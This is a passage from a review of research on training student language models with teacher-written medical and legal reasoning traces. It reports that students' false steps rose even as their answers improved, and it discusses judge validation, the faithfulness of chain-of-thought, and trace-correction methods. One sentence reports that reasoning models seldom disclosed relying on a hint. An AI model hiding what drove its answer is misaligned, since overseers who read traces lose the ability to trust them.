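Teacher-written traces are also very cheap. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind MedS3, trained a student on 20,356 traces of at most 2,048 tokens each from DeepSeek-V3.2, a large Chinese model. The Decoder's *Deepseek slashes API prices by up to 75 percent* lists a price of $0.42 per million output tokens for an experimental version of this model. At that price, the traces would have cost at most $18, not counting the input and the discarded attempts.

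Having physicians read them would have cost much more. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of AI advice on how urgently patients need care, researchers paid US physicians $200 an hour to annotate cases. DeepSeek's traces average between five and six steps, so reading all 20,356 once, at one minute per step, would take about 1,900 hours and cost more than $380,000 at that rate. The gap is similar for grading checklists, which in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) cost about $29.50 each when a clinician produced them and $0.02 when a model did.

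Developers usually screen a teacher's traces by answer filtering, in which a program keeps a trace only if its final answer matches the answer key. *OctoMed* (2025), a recipe for medical models that also process images, filters traces this way and calls the accepted ones "high-quality teacher rationales". But the program checks only the answer, so the anaemia trace would pass despite its ferritin mistake.

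Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, read traces that a version of GPT-3 had written for multiple-choice questions about dates, and found faulty reasoning in 28% of the traces with right answers. Students trained on all the traces with right answers still scored 5 to 11 points higher than students trained only on those with sound reasoning, because the larger set had more examples. When both sets were the same size, students trained on the checked traces scored 5 to 8 points higher. A developer who wants only right answers and can produce more traces for a few dollars therefore has little reason to pay for checking. Ho and colleagues measured only whether the students' answers were right, so the comparison doesn't show how many false steps the students wrote.

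### Two right answers for every question

Jiang and colleagues set out to count the false steps. They had a teacher model write traces for the 10,178 training questions in MedQA and kept two with correct answers for each question. If the teacher got a question wrong five times in a row, they showed it the answer before having it write a trace. These hinted traces made up 4.3% of the total, or 870.

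The researchers trained the student model, Qwen3-8B, with LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged. For each large weight matrix, LoRA trains two small matrices and adds their product to the large one. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, this meant training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training took seven to eight hours in total.

Training made the student more likely to produce the teacher's words. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of a trace, the loss is

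L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | question, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The sum covers only the trace, so the student did not learn to write the questions. The formula does not distinguish facts from style. Suppose the teacher writes that inflammation raises ferritin and the student gives "raises" a probability of 0.6. The loss for that word is −ln 0.6 = 0.51, whether the other 0.4 goes to "increases", which is equally true, or to "lowers", which is false.

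### Where the better answers came from

The student's accuracy on MedQA's 1,273 test questions rose from 72.9% to 76.3% with one trace per question, generated by always choosing the most probable next word. With self-consistency over 64 traces, it rose from 74.7% to 84.4%.

The student's confidence also became more accurate. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The expected calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy, fell from 9.6 to 3.4 percentage points. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence in an answer and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), fell from 0.158 to 0.106. A developer would conclude from these figures that the training had worked.

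Self-consistency improved more than single answers because the right option had already been close to winning the vote on many questions. Before training, it won on 951 questions and came second on another 196. Training moved it into first place on 123 of those 196 and on 36 others where it had ranked lower or had not appeared at all, but the student now got 40 questions wrong that it had previously got right. The average share of the 64 traces with the right answer rose only from 71.4% to 76.2%. The student mostly learned to favor answers that already appeared in its traces, which it could do without learning much new medicine.

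### Judging one step at a time

For each test question, Jiang and colleagues audited the reasoning in one of the student's 64 traces from before training, one of its 64 from after training, and one trace from the teacher. A program split each trace at its numbered points, or into paragraphs if it had none, and kept at most 12 steps per trace.

Kimi-K2.6, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, then labelled each step separately as correct, an error or uncertain. It was given the question, the answer options, the right answer and the step, but not the rest of the trace, so a convincing overall argument could not make its labels more lenient. Its prompt included four worked examples and instructions to ignore tone, hedging and apparent confidence, and to judge only whether the underlying medical claim was wrong.

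The step-error rate leaves out the uncertain steps.

| Traces written by | Correct | Error | Uncertain | Step-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 7,081 | 3,117 | 997 | 30.6% |
| Student after training | 4,058 | 4,113 | 791 | 50.3% |
| Teacher | 5,700 | 1,194 | 301 | 17.3% |

After training, the student had a far higher rate of false steps than either its teacher or the same model before training. It probably learned to write the kind of sentence the teacher writes without learning all the facts such sentences need. The teacher's traces contain too few false steps for the student to have copied most of its own from them.

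The rate of false steps rose because the average trace had more false steps (3.2, up from 2.4) and fewer correct ones (3.2, down from 5.6). If the number of correct steps had stayed the same, the rate would have risen only to 37%.

Pooling all steps gives long traces more weight than short ones, so Jiang and colleagues also compared the two versions of the student question by question. Suppose that on one question, one of two steps is false both before and after training. On another, the number of false steps rises from two to six out of ten. The pooled rate rises from 3 in 12 to 7 in 12, or 33 percentage points. The paired increase is 20 points, the average of 0 and 40, because each question counts equally.

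In the audit, the paired increase was 16.1 points (95% confidence interval 14.5 to 17.7), compared with 19.8 points for the pooled rate. The paired comparison covers the 1,086 questions on which both traces had at least one step that Kimi labelled as correct or an error. Since the questions are the same before and after training, harder questions can't explain the increase. The confidence interval doesn't account for variation between training runs, because the researchers trained each student only once.

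### Two clinical experts check the judge

A language model produced all these labels, and those for the teacher's steps, at least, seem too harsh. In an earlier version of the paper, one clinical expert labelled 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. The expert's labels gave step-error rates of 27.4% for the student before training, 40.7% for the student after training and 2.4% for the teacher, whereas Kimi's labels gave the teacher a rate of 17.3%. The sample was stratified, as in the method for saving expert time described earlier, and the researchers weighted the results to match the full set of steps.

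In the current version, two clinical experts labeled 450 blinded steps. Their labels again gave gaps of about 13 points between the student before and after training. The two experts agreed moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.556), so many individual labels are open to dispute.

The gap in the experts' labels is about two thirds of the 19.8 points in Kimi's labels, and it is much less precise. If the 450 steps were a simple random sample with a third from each source, the 95% confidence interval for a gap of 13 points would run from about 2 to 24. The experts' labels thus support the finding that false steps became more common, but not the claim that half of the trained student's steps are false. Jiang and colleagues warn against reading Kimi's percentages that way.

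Two smaller judges also found more errors after training, but their results are weak evidence. The step-error rate rose from 9.7% to 17.3% according to GLM-4-32B and from 18.2% to 26.0% according to Hunyuan-A13B. When told to ignore style, both marked more than 60% of steps as uncertain. If every uncertain step counts as correct, the increase shrinks to 1.6 points for GLM and 0.25 for Hunyuan. Kimi marked only 9% of steps as uncertain, and its increase stays at about 18 points whether those steps count as correct or as errors. On steps where the two smaller judges gave the same label, the increase was 9.8 points.

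### Could the comparison itself be unfair?

Training changed the student's writing style as well as its facts. The student often wrote numbered outlines before training and smoother prose afterwards, and a judge might treat the two differently even when told to ignore style. When GLM's instructions did not mention style, its gap was 14.3 points instead of 7.7, so a judge without that instruction counts some confident phrasing as error.

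Jiang and colleagues tested this by swapping the styles. Kimi rewrote the untrained student's steps as prose and the trained student's steps as outlines, then judged the new versions. The gap did not shrink. The test has a weakness because Kimi also checked whether its own rewrites kept the original meaning. If it corrected or introduced mistakes while rewriting, that check might have missed the changes. Using a different model for the rewriting would have been safer.

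The table compares this test with three others, all of them on the first 500 questions.

| Version of the audit | Before training | After training | Paired increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audit, all questions | 30.6% | 50.3% | 16.1 points |
| Styles swapped | 26.1% | 47.7% | 18.6 points |
| Traces cut into sentence chunks | 60.1% | 77.5% | 13.4 points |
| Traces cut every fixed number of words | 59.1% | 77.3% | 15.2 points |
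| Right answer hidden from the judge | 28.8% | 46.2% | 14.2 points |

The two middle tests deal with how the program splits a trace into steps. A prose paragraph can contain several claims and counts as false if any of them is, while a numbered point may contain only one. The trained student wrote more prose, so its step-error rate could have risen even if its individual claims were no less reliable. Splitting both versions' traces by the same rule removes most of the outlines' advantage.

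The rates in these tests are much higher because the pieces are longer. If each sentence chunk contained three independent claims, chunk error rates of 60.1% and 77.5% would mean that 26% and 39% of claims were false. That 13-point gap happens to match the experts'. The real number of claims per chunk is unknown, but the calculation shows how strongly a step-error rate depends on step length.

False steps are also more common late in a trace. Before training, the step-error rate was 8.9% in the first fifth of the student's traces and 46.0% in the last fifth. But training raised the rate at every position, by between 10.0 and 29.3 points, and among steps of similar length the gap was still 17.4 points. The gap also changed little with the choice of trace, averaging 19.1 points for the second, third and fourth of the 64 traces on 200 questions.

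Showing Kimi the right answer could also have biased its judgements. If the answer is iron deficiency, a judge might mark the true step "thalassaemia would also explain the small cells" as an error because it points to another diagnosis. For the answer-blind test, the researchers hid the answer and told Kimi not to penalise a step for considering an alternative. The overall gap remained, so seeing the answer can't explain most of it.

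The hinted traces had a disproportionately large effect. A teacher that is shown the answer after failing five times has to justify a conclusion it could not reach by itself, and may well invent reasons. When Jiang and colleagues trained another student without these 870 traces, about a quarter of the gap disappeared. If the effects of traces add up, a hinted trace did roughly seven times as much harm as an ordinary one.

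Each student was trained only once, so part of that quarter could be chance. The hinted traces also came from the questions the teacher found hardest, so the difficulty of the questions, rather than the hint, may have caused the harm. Still, leaving such traces out has almost no downside and seems sensible, though three quarters of the gap came from traces in which the teacher had found the right answer by itself.

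### False steps behind right answers

Answer filtering would work if false steps usually led to wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues tested this on the 784 questions that the audited traces answered correctly both before and after training. The step-error rate on these questions was 22.1% before training and 37.5% after. The paired increase was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 10.2 to 14.1). After training, traces with right answers contained more than two false steps on average.

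A wrong answer is some evidence of false steps. On the 207 questions where both traces ended in a wrong answer, the step-error rates were much higher, at 49.4% before training and 74.8% after. Keeping only the trained student's traces with right answers would leave 943 of the 1,273 and lower the step-error rate from 50.3% to 40.5%. That is still higher than the 30.6% for all the traces the student wrote before training, whether their answers were right or wrong.

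This matters most when developers reuse traces. They can train a second student on the first one's output, checking only the final answers. The second student would then imitate traces in which two steps in five are false, by Kimi's count. It might do worse than the first student, whose teacher had a step-error rate of 17.3%, but Jiang and colleagues did not test this.

Jiang and colleagues describe several ways a model can take a false step and still reach the right answer. It may recover in later steps, or the false step may concern an option that was wrong anyway. Suppose an exam question about the anaemic woman offers both iron deficiency and thalassaemia, and the student writes, "Thalassaemia makes red cells larger than normal, so it cannot explain her small cells." Thalassaemia actually makes red cells smaller. But that option was wrong for other reasons, and her ferritin of 6 µg/L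 still leads the student to iron deficiency. A filter would keep the trace because the answer is right, but a medical student who learned from it might later miss a case of thalassaemia.

Self-consistency also hides false steps because the vote uses only the option letters, so 64 traces can agree on an answer while giving different and partly false reasons for it. Most of the newly correct answers came from the 196 questions where the right option had come second before training. On those questions, the step-error rate rose by 10.9 points in the part of the sample that Kimi judged.

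The increase in false steps doesn't seem to come from the trained student picking an answer first and then writing something that sounds like a justification. Jiang and colleagues tested this by cutting off each trace after every step, adding "The answer is (" and reading the probabilities of the four options. With no steps written, the student gave its eventual answer a probability of 0.75 before training and 0.64 after training. The trained student also settled on that answer slightly later, after 1.69 steps on average instead of 1.35. It was therefore less committed to an answer when it began to write, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. The test doesn't show which steps influenced the answer, and the researchers can't fully explain why false steps increased.

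### Differential diagnosis and the missing warning

A program used keywords to sort the steps into types of reasoning, such as stating a fact, ruling out an option or correcting an earlier claim. The step-error rate rose in every type, mostly by 16 to 20 percentage points. It rose most in differential diagnosis steps, which propose or compare possible diagnoses, from 31.1% to 61.8%.

These steps are hard to get right because they require true statements about several diseases at once. A step that compares iron deficiency, thalassaemia and the anaemia of chronic inflammation has to describe the red cells and ferritin correctly for all three, but the answer key confirms only the final diagnosis. Many of the errors Jiang and colleagues describe were close to correct. For example, the student model named the right class of disease but overstated how strongly a finding points to it.

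The size of this rise is doubtful, however, because steps that weigh other diagnoses are the ones a judge with the answer key might penalise unfairly. When the answer was hidden from the judge, the step-error rate for differential diagnosis rose from 33.2% to 43.3%, but the paired increase of 8.0 points could be due to chance (p = 0.071). The evidence that these steps worsened most is therefore much weaker than the evidence that false steps increased overall.

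Language models often use words such as "may", "likely" or "suggests" for less certain claims. After training, the student's hedging still helped distinguish less reliable steps from more reliable ones within a trace. A hedged step was 24.6 percentage points more likely to contain an error than an unhedged one before training, and 23.1 points more likely after.

But the paper's measure of the student's hedging rose only from 0.40 to 0.42, while the step-error rate rose by almost 20 points. If the hedging measure is the share of steps with a hedge, about 21% of unhedged steps were false before training and about 41% after it. Unhedged steps were then nearly as unreliable as hedged steps had been before training, when about 45% of those were false. A doctor who had learned how far to trust the earlier version's unhedged statements would trust the new version's far too much.

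The student could still hedge after training. Jiang and colleagues found a pattern in the untrained model's internal activity that controls hedging words. When they removed it, the total probability of a fixed list of these words fell from 0.504 to 0.0017 at points where the model would often have hedged. Comparisons with the trained model suggest that the pattern still controlled hedging after training. Training had taught the student to use hedging words about as often as before, and nothing in the loss required it to use more of them as its statements became less reliable.

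The student's internal activity may also retain some information about its errors. A simple classifier using that activity gave a false step a higher risk score than a correct one about 82% of the time, both before and after training. It succeeded partly by recognising late steps, which are more often false, so the result doesn't show that the student represented which of its claims were wrong. The better calibration doesn't help identify false steps either, because it concerns the student's confidence in its final answer.

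Training on medical traces can make a model's steps more factual. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, an earlier model that had not been trained as an assistant, on a public set of medical traces. GPT-4o extracted the fact behind each step and compared it with passages from medical textbooks. The share of steps that agreed with the textbooks rose from 49.7% to 63.4%.

The same researchers also measured each step's information gain, or how much it reduced another model's uncertainty about the right answer. The average gain per step fell from 0.39 to 0.22, so the steps became more accurate but contributed less to the answer. The two studies used different judges and traces, which may partly explain why their results on factual accuracy differ. The starting model probably matters too. Half of the untrained Qwen2.5 model's steps contradicted the textbooks, so it had more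 medicine to learn from the traces than Qwen3-8B did. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that a student model that started out much weaker made fewer false steps after training.

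## When copying a teacher adds false steps, and whether that matters

Jiang and colleagues attribute the extra false steps to how little an exam answer reveals about the reasoning behind it. The answer key confirms that the anaemic woman has iron deficiency, but not the trace's claims about red cells, ferritin or thalassaemia. A capable student model can learn fairly quickly to pick the right option more often and to write in the teacher's style. Learning the fact behind every sentence is much harder, so the student ends up writing sentences that sound expert but may get the facts wrong.

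In one example from the audit, the student chose the right option both before and after training, and both traces discussed the same wrong option. The physiology was correct in the earlier trace, but the later one confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it. Kimi and both clinical experts marked that step as false.

If this explanation is right, training should do less harm to students with more medical knowledge, and little harm in subjects where the reasoning is short and closely tied to the answer. A student with very little knowledge might even write more accurate steps after training, because it has so much to learn from the teacher.

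### Other students and a weaker teacher

Jiang and colleagues trained four more students on the same teacher's traces. The table gives results for one trace on each of 500 MedQA questions.

| Student | Right answers, before and after | Step-error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6%, 74.4% | 29.7%, 49.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6%, 80.8% | 31.5%, 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8%, 84.2% | 22.8%, 30.6% |
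| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.8%, 73.6% | 31.2%, 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6%, 67.6% | 56.5%, 49.1% |

The results for the larger Qwen models fit the explanation. In a question-by-question comparison, the step-error rate rose by 3.9 points for the 14B student and 5.2 points for the 32B student, versus about 16 points for the 8B student. The confidence intervals for the 14B and 32B students (1.6 to 6.4 and 3.0 to 7.4) overlap too much to tell which increase was larger.

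Mistral-7B, the weakest student, seems to have written true steps more often after training. However, Kimi marked 14.9% of its steps as uncertain after training, compared with 0.1% before. The improvement would be about 15 points if all the uncertain steps were correct, and would disappear if they were all false. Mistral also rarely numbered its steps, so the program often had to split its traces by paragraph.

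The step-error rate rose less with a weaker teacher, at least by Kimi's ratings. When Qwen3-14B wrote the training traces for Qwen3-8B, the rate rose to 41.1%, an increase about half as large as with DeepSeek's traces. But self-consistency accuracy rose by only 4.1 points, less than half the gain with DeepSeek, so the weaker teacher offered no better tradeoff between accuracy and step errors. Ratings from the two smaller judges differed little between the students. The step-error rates were 15.6% with the weaker teacher and 17.3% with DeepSeek when GLM was the judge, and 26.4% and 26.0% when Hunyuan was.

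### Other exams and subjects

On MedMCQA, the accuracy of the student trained on MedQA barely changed (from 59.6% to 59.4%), but its step-error rate rose from 32.2% to 49.5%. On MedBullets5, a set of harder patient cases, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 57.4%, but the share of text chunks with an error also rose, from 65.5% to 78.4%. The teacher's rate on these cases was only 44.3%.

Jiang and colleagues then trained a separate student on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions with short explanations. The student's step-error rate fell only slightly, from 9.2% to 8.6%. This fits the explanation above, but before training, the student already answered 92.6% of the questions correctly and presumably knew most of the science, so the test can't separate the effect of that knowledge from that of the short explanations.

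The mathematics results fit less well. On GSM8K, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so the steps should stay accurate if the answers do. Accuracy hardly changed (92.4% to 92.6%), but the step-error rate rose from 6.7% to 11.3%. The increase is small in percentage points but proportionally about as large as the one on MedQA. Jiang and colleagues point out that the teacher's own solutions had more false steps (8.8%) than the untrained student's, and they found the same on competition problems from MATH. The student may simply have copied a worse way of writing out solutions. Kimi also labelled 13.5% of the trained student's steps as uncertain, and the increase could be anywhere from 3.1 to 15.9 points depending on how one counts uncertain steps.

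A student can also add false steps when its training traces contain none. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. Every training trace was valid and had at most 15 operations. On new problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of the right answers came with an invalid trace. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% did. About half of those invalid traces contained no faulty arithmetic or undefined symbols. They used a quantity that the calculation did not call for, which a reader would notice only by comparing the trace with the problem. These errors did not come from missing medical knowledge, but they arose in a similar way, because the models kept the form of a valid solution while getting its content wrong.

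### Where the extra right answers came from

Training corrected 159 majority votes on MedQA, and in 123 of them the right option had already been the runner-up. If 30 of a student's 64 traces diagnose thalassaemia and 26 diagnose iron deficiency, switching three traces from thalassaemia to iron deficiency changes the result, even if the student has learned no new facts. The actual shift was larger than in this example. On questions where the right option had come second, it gained 28 percentage points, or about 18 of 64 votes.

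When none of the 64 traces contained the right answer, training seldom helped. It corrected the answers to 7 of 48 such questions on MedQA, 4 of 287 on MedMCQA and 4 of 78 on MedBullets5. The untrained student's votes alone predicted fairly well which of its wrong answers training would correct.

The step-error rate rose by 15.1 points on questions where the right option had already won the vote and by 19.3 points on those where it had come second. The extra errors therefore don't come only from hard questions that the student had just learned to answer.

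Jiang and colleagues have not identified what in the training causes the errors. Their tests count against two simple explanations, that the student picks its answer before it writes its reasoning and that it loses the ability to hedge. Keeping the layers most involved in hedging unchanged during training made no clear difference. The step-error rate was 43.7% with those layers frozen and 44.3% without.

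They also did not test directly whether the student lacks the facts. One could ask it, outside any exam question, whether inflammation raises or lowers ferritin, and do the same for the facts behind a few hundred other false steps. If it usually answered correctly, missing knowledge would be a poor explanation for the false steps, and the fault would lie in how the student uses those facts when it writes a trace.

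### Learning from traces with mistakes

A developer who only needs right answers may not care whether copying a teacher adds false steps, because in several experiments student models learned a great deal from reasoning traces that were wrong, scrambled or irrelevant.

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32B model on 4,618 mathematical traces and then on damaged versions of them. *The Emperor’s New Reasoning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave a 7B mathematics model only ten examples. The table shows average accuracy on each study's own benchmarks.

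| Training examples | 32B model, 4,618 traces | 7B model, 10 traces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 37.8% |
| Correct | 66.3% | 64.0% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% | 62.6% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% | not tested |
| Garbled characters | not tested | 51.6% |
| Steps in random order | 56.1% | 52.4% |
| Reasoning that doesn't match the solution | not tested | 46.7% |
| Final answers only | not tested | 8.3% |

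Traces with wrong answers were nearly as useful as correct ones in both studies, but such traces may still contain mostly sound steps. The order of the steps clearly mattered, since shuffling all of them eliminated the 32B model's gain. Replacing every digit at random, instead of 70% of them, lowered its accuracy to 2.7%.

Yang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to format, since ten examples can hardly teach a model much mathematics. Their argument is persuasive up to a point, but the mismatched examples also had the right format and produced only about a third of the gain from correct examples.

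How much a garbled explanation harms a student model depends heavily on whether it comes before or after the answer. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained small students on commonsense questions with explanations from a larger model. GPT-2 answered 63.1% of one set correctly without explanations, 67.2% when the explanation came before the answer and 70.9% when it came after. Shuffling the words of an explanation placed after the answer lowered accuracy only to 69.6%. Fifteen influential words worked as well as the whole explanation, while 15 words merely similar to the answer hardly helped. A student trained with the explanation last can answer without first writing any of it. When the shuffled explanation came first, accuracy fell to 34.6%. Medical student models like the one in the audit write their reasoning first, so the results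 for explanations placed after the answer don't apply to them.

Shortening traces also lowers accuracy somewhat. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) had language models cut correct traces, many of them medical, to between 9% and 21% of their original length on average. A 9B student reached 86.6% accuracy when trained on full traces and 83.4% or 81.7% when trained on shortened ones, depending on which model shortened them. Every student did best with full traces, and training on answers alone was consistently worse.

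The teacher does not need to be stronger than the student. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, a 7B model that solved 60.2% of MATH problems trained on reasoning traces from a 1.5B model that solved 59.0%. The 7B model then solved 71.2% after training on all the traces and 79.0% after training on only those with correct answers, close to the 80.2% it reached through reinforcement learning. Keeping only the traces with correct answers raised average accuracy for all seven pairs of teacher and student, so the correctness of the final answer still mattered.

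### Wrong steps on purpose

In these experiments nobody knew exactly which steps were false. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) used questions about short texts, for which a program could write traces that were correct or incorrect by design. Each trace named the type of question and the relevant fact, and the final answer was always right. On questions about overlapping events, a 1.7B student scored 63.9% after training on incorrect traces and 52.9% after training on correct ones. On web-search questions, it scored 20.3% with incorrect traces and 26.3% with correct ones. A larger student also did slightly better with correct traces on the overlapping events, so neither kind of trace reliably leads to better answers.

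The effect on the traces was much clearer. On the overlapping events, the 1.7B student named the relevant fact 79.0% of the time after training on correct traces and 56.9% after training on incorrect ones. Comparing only the answers would have favored the student trained on incorrect traces, even though it cited the wrong fact more often.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to solve mazes by pairing each training maze with a trace from a different maze. These models solved 83.3% of new mazes, compared with 79.9% for models trained on correct traces and 10.0% for models trained without traces. Further reinforcement learning raised another model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its right answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Medicine may differ, since *Knowledge or Reasoning?* found that reinforcement learning removed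 inaccurate statements from medical traces.

Models trained on swapped traces did much worse on Puduppully and colleagues' word problems. On problems of familiar length, they got 81.7% right, compared with 87.6% for a model trained without traces. On problems with 20 operations, they fell to 16.5%, about the level of guessing, while a model trained on valid traces reached 83.3%. Perhaps irrelevant traces do less damage in mazes because the path is a series of steps, so the model can work out the solution while writing it. The answer to a word problem is a single number, much like the single letter that answers a multiple-choice exam question.

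### Does a trace show how the model reached its answer?

A model produces text one token at a time, and its earlier tokens can carry intermediate results forward. *State over Tokens* (2025) separates this function from the meaning a person reads in the same words. A false sentence could still help the model compute an answer. *Position* (2025), from Kambhampati's group, which also produced the maze study, argues that people should stop treating such text as a record of thinking.

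Tests on medical questions support some of this scepticism. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) removed one step at a time from models' traces for MedQA questions and had the models answer again. According to the review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed, and removal helped about as often as it hurt. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), removing any single step changed the answer to fewer than 2% of 486 medical questions.

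These tests may understate how much models use their traces, because a trace often contains several reasons that are each enough to support the answer. Without the step about small red cells, for example, the ferritin of 6 in the anaemia trace would still point to iron deficiency. Jiang and colleagues' student also became more confident in its eventual answer as it wrote, so its traces probably played some part in producing that answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) argues that a model's dependence on its trace also varies with the difficulty of the task. It also cites evidence that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they disclosed this less than 20% of the time, so a trace can leave out what decided the answer.

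### Why the steps still have to be true

Jiang and colleagues reply that a false step can do harm even if the model would have given the same answer without it. A clinician may apply the false claim to her next patient, and a developer who reuses the trace passes the claim on to another model.

Someone who reads traces to find out whether a model is doing something unsafe needs the steps to be true and also to reflect what drove the model's behaviour. A trace whose medical statements are all correct could still hide what drove it.

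The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the experiments answer different questions.

| Question | Test | Who can do it in medicine? |
|---|---|---|
| Does training on the traces improve answers? | Compare answers with a key | A computer |
| Are the steps true? | Judge each step | A specialist |
| Did a step affect the answer? | Remove or change it and run the model again | A computer |

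If a product shows only its answers and nobody will reuse the traces, a developer has little reason to pay specialists to check every training step. The specialists would do more good checking the answer key, which training and testing both depend on. Most of the evidence that uncorrected traces don't harm the answers comes from mathematics and puzzles, so a developer should still confirm this on medical questions.

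If clinicians will read the traces, specialists should check the ones the trained student writes, because a fairly accurate teacher did not produce an accurate student. Having two experts label 450 steps, as in the audit, takes 15 hours in total and costs $2,250, assuming one minute per step and $150 an hour. A sample of that size is too small to measure the error rate precisely, but large enough to reveal a large increase.

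Bhambri and colleagues suggest training models on one text and showing people another. In their survey of 100 people, readers rated long traces from DeepSeek-R1 about 3.3 out of 5 for helping them understand the answer, compared with 4.9 for short, correct traces written by a program. Yet training on the long traces produced the most accurate answers for most of the student models tested. A medical developer could train on the long traces and show doctors a separate explanation, but a specialist would have to check that explanation as well, since it could also contain errors about ferritin.

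## Correcting expert and teacher traces before training

If doctors or lawyers will read a student model's reasoning traces, a developer can try to correct the training traces before the model learns from them. Four methods from 2026 do this cheaply by leaving nearly all the correcting to a model. That model works from known answers in LegalDrill, a database of medical facts in MedCoach, explicit rules in CausalOPD, and human experts' solutions in DAIL.

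### LegalDrill and a small model's typical mistakes

In *LegalDrill*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models with only 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, which a company can run on its own computers instead of sending confidential documents elsewhere. The method has four steps:

1. The student answers yes-or-no questions about legal documents and writes out its reasoning.
2. A larger model, the audit agent, compares each response with the known answer and looks for common legal mistakes. It turns each mistake into a general instruction, such as "Ignore the time frame when calculating the limitation period", which goes into a bank.
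3. For each training question, a program draws several instructions from the bank. The teacher follows each one to write a flawed response with the wrong answer, then writes a sound response with the right one.
4. The student rates both responses, and a program keeps the pairs that confuse it.

The rating s is the probability the student gives to the word "correct", divided by its total probability for "correct" and "incorrect". A pair's difficulty is

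difficulty = s(flawed response) − s(sound response)

If the student rates the flawed response 0.8 and the sound one 0.6, the pair's difficulty is 0.2. The student first learns to imitate the sound responses from pairs whose difficulty is above a threshold. Further training makes each sound response more probable relative to its flawed partner. One or two thousand pairs were usually enough.

The table shows results for the 1.7B student. The first four tests come from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks, and the last two use documents from the financial industry. The teacher was Qwen3-30B for the LegalBench tests and GPT-4o for the financial ones. Another model, Qwen3-8B, judged the reasoning.

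| Test | Right answers, before and after | Reasoning passed, before and after | Passed among right answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer contracts | 79%, 96% | 70%, 89% | 89%, 93% |
| Contract clauses | 87%, 93% | 81%, 83% | 93%, 89% |
| Tax law | 66%, 73% | 37%, 42% | 56%, 58% |
| Privacy policies | 47%, 85% | 30%, 59% | 64%, 69% |
| Powers of attorney | 78%, 92% | 50%, 73% | 64%, 79% |
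| Trust documents | 79%, 90% | 51%, 70% | 65%, 78% |

The judge had to fail any response with a wrong answer, so the reasoning score rises automatically when answers improve. The last column removes this effect by dividing the reasoning score by the share of right answers. After this adjustment, the results are mixed on the public tests and clearly improve on the financial documents.

The judge is also questionable because it may favour the style of its own model family. On consumer contracts, Qwen3-30B and GPT-4o both answered 98% of questions correctly, but the judge passed the reasoning behind 94% of Qwen's correct answers and only 83% of GPT-4o's.

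### What a lawyer might have noticed

Legal experts supplied the yes-or-no answers for the financial documents, but Li and colleagues do not report that a lawyer checked the reasoning. One of their published examples suggests that this check was needed.

In the example, a privacy policy allows an app to automatically collect data, including Wi-Fi MAC addresses, which identify network devices. The question is whether the policy describes third parties, such as advertising networks, collecting these addresses, and the official answer is yes.

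The teacher's "sound" response claims that the clause lets third parties collect the address, but the quoted clause mentions only the app and refers to another section for examples. The response also cites a restriction on precise location data that is not in the clause. The "flawed" response correctly objects that the quoted text does not mention collection by third parties, and a lawyer might well prefer it. After training, the student answered yes, giving as one reason that automatic collection often involves third parties.

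Selecting difficult pairs can make this problem worse. Suppose the teacher prefers the worse response in 5 of 100 pairs, and the student recognises the better response 80% of the time. With a threshold of zero, the program would keep 19 of the 95 good pairs and 4 of the 5 bad ones, raising the share of bad pairs from 5% to 17%. A developer with a little money for lawyers could have them read the selected pairs, where bad ones would be more than three times as common as in a random sample.

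### MedCoach and its medical knowledge graph

*MedCoach* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) placed a third model, the coach, between teacher and student. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, wrote traces for about 1,000 medical exam questions. The coach, DeepSeek-V3, divided the questions into about 9,000 sub-questions and looked for the passage in the trace that answered each one. A program confirmed an exact match for about 6,000.

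The program then searched PrimeKG, a knowledge graph with about four million links between drugs, diseases, proteins, symptoms and other entities. A typical link records that doctors use a certain drug for a certain disease. The coach discarded irrelevant links and used the others to rewrite the passage as a direct answer to its sub-question. It also wrote false versions of some answers by adding an irrelevant fact, swapping a drug or disease for a similar one, or reversing a relationship. The student learned to answer the sub-questions, then to prefer the correct versions to the false ones, and finally to write the complete corrected traces.

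The next table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B on MedQA and on average over five medical benchmarks.

| Training | Average | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| Copying the teacher's traces | 62.5% | 65.2% |
| Adding sub-questions | 63.8% | 67.6% |
| Adding facts from the graph | 64.3% | 71.8% |
| Adding false versions | 65.0% | 73.7% |

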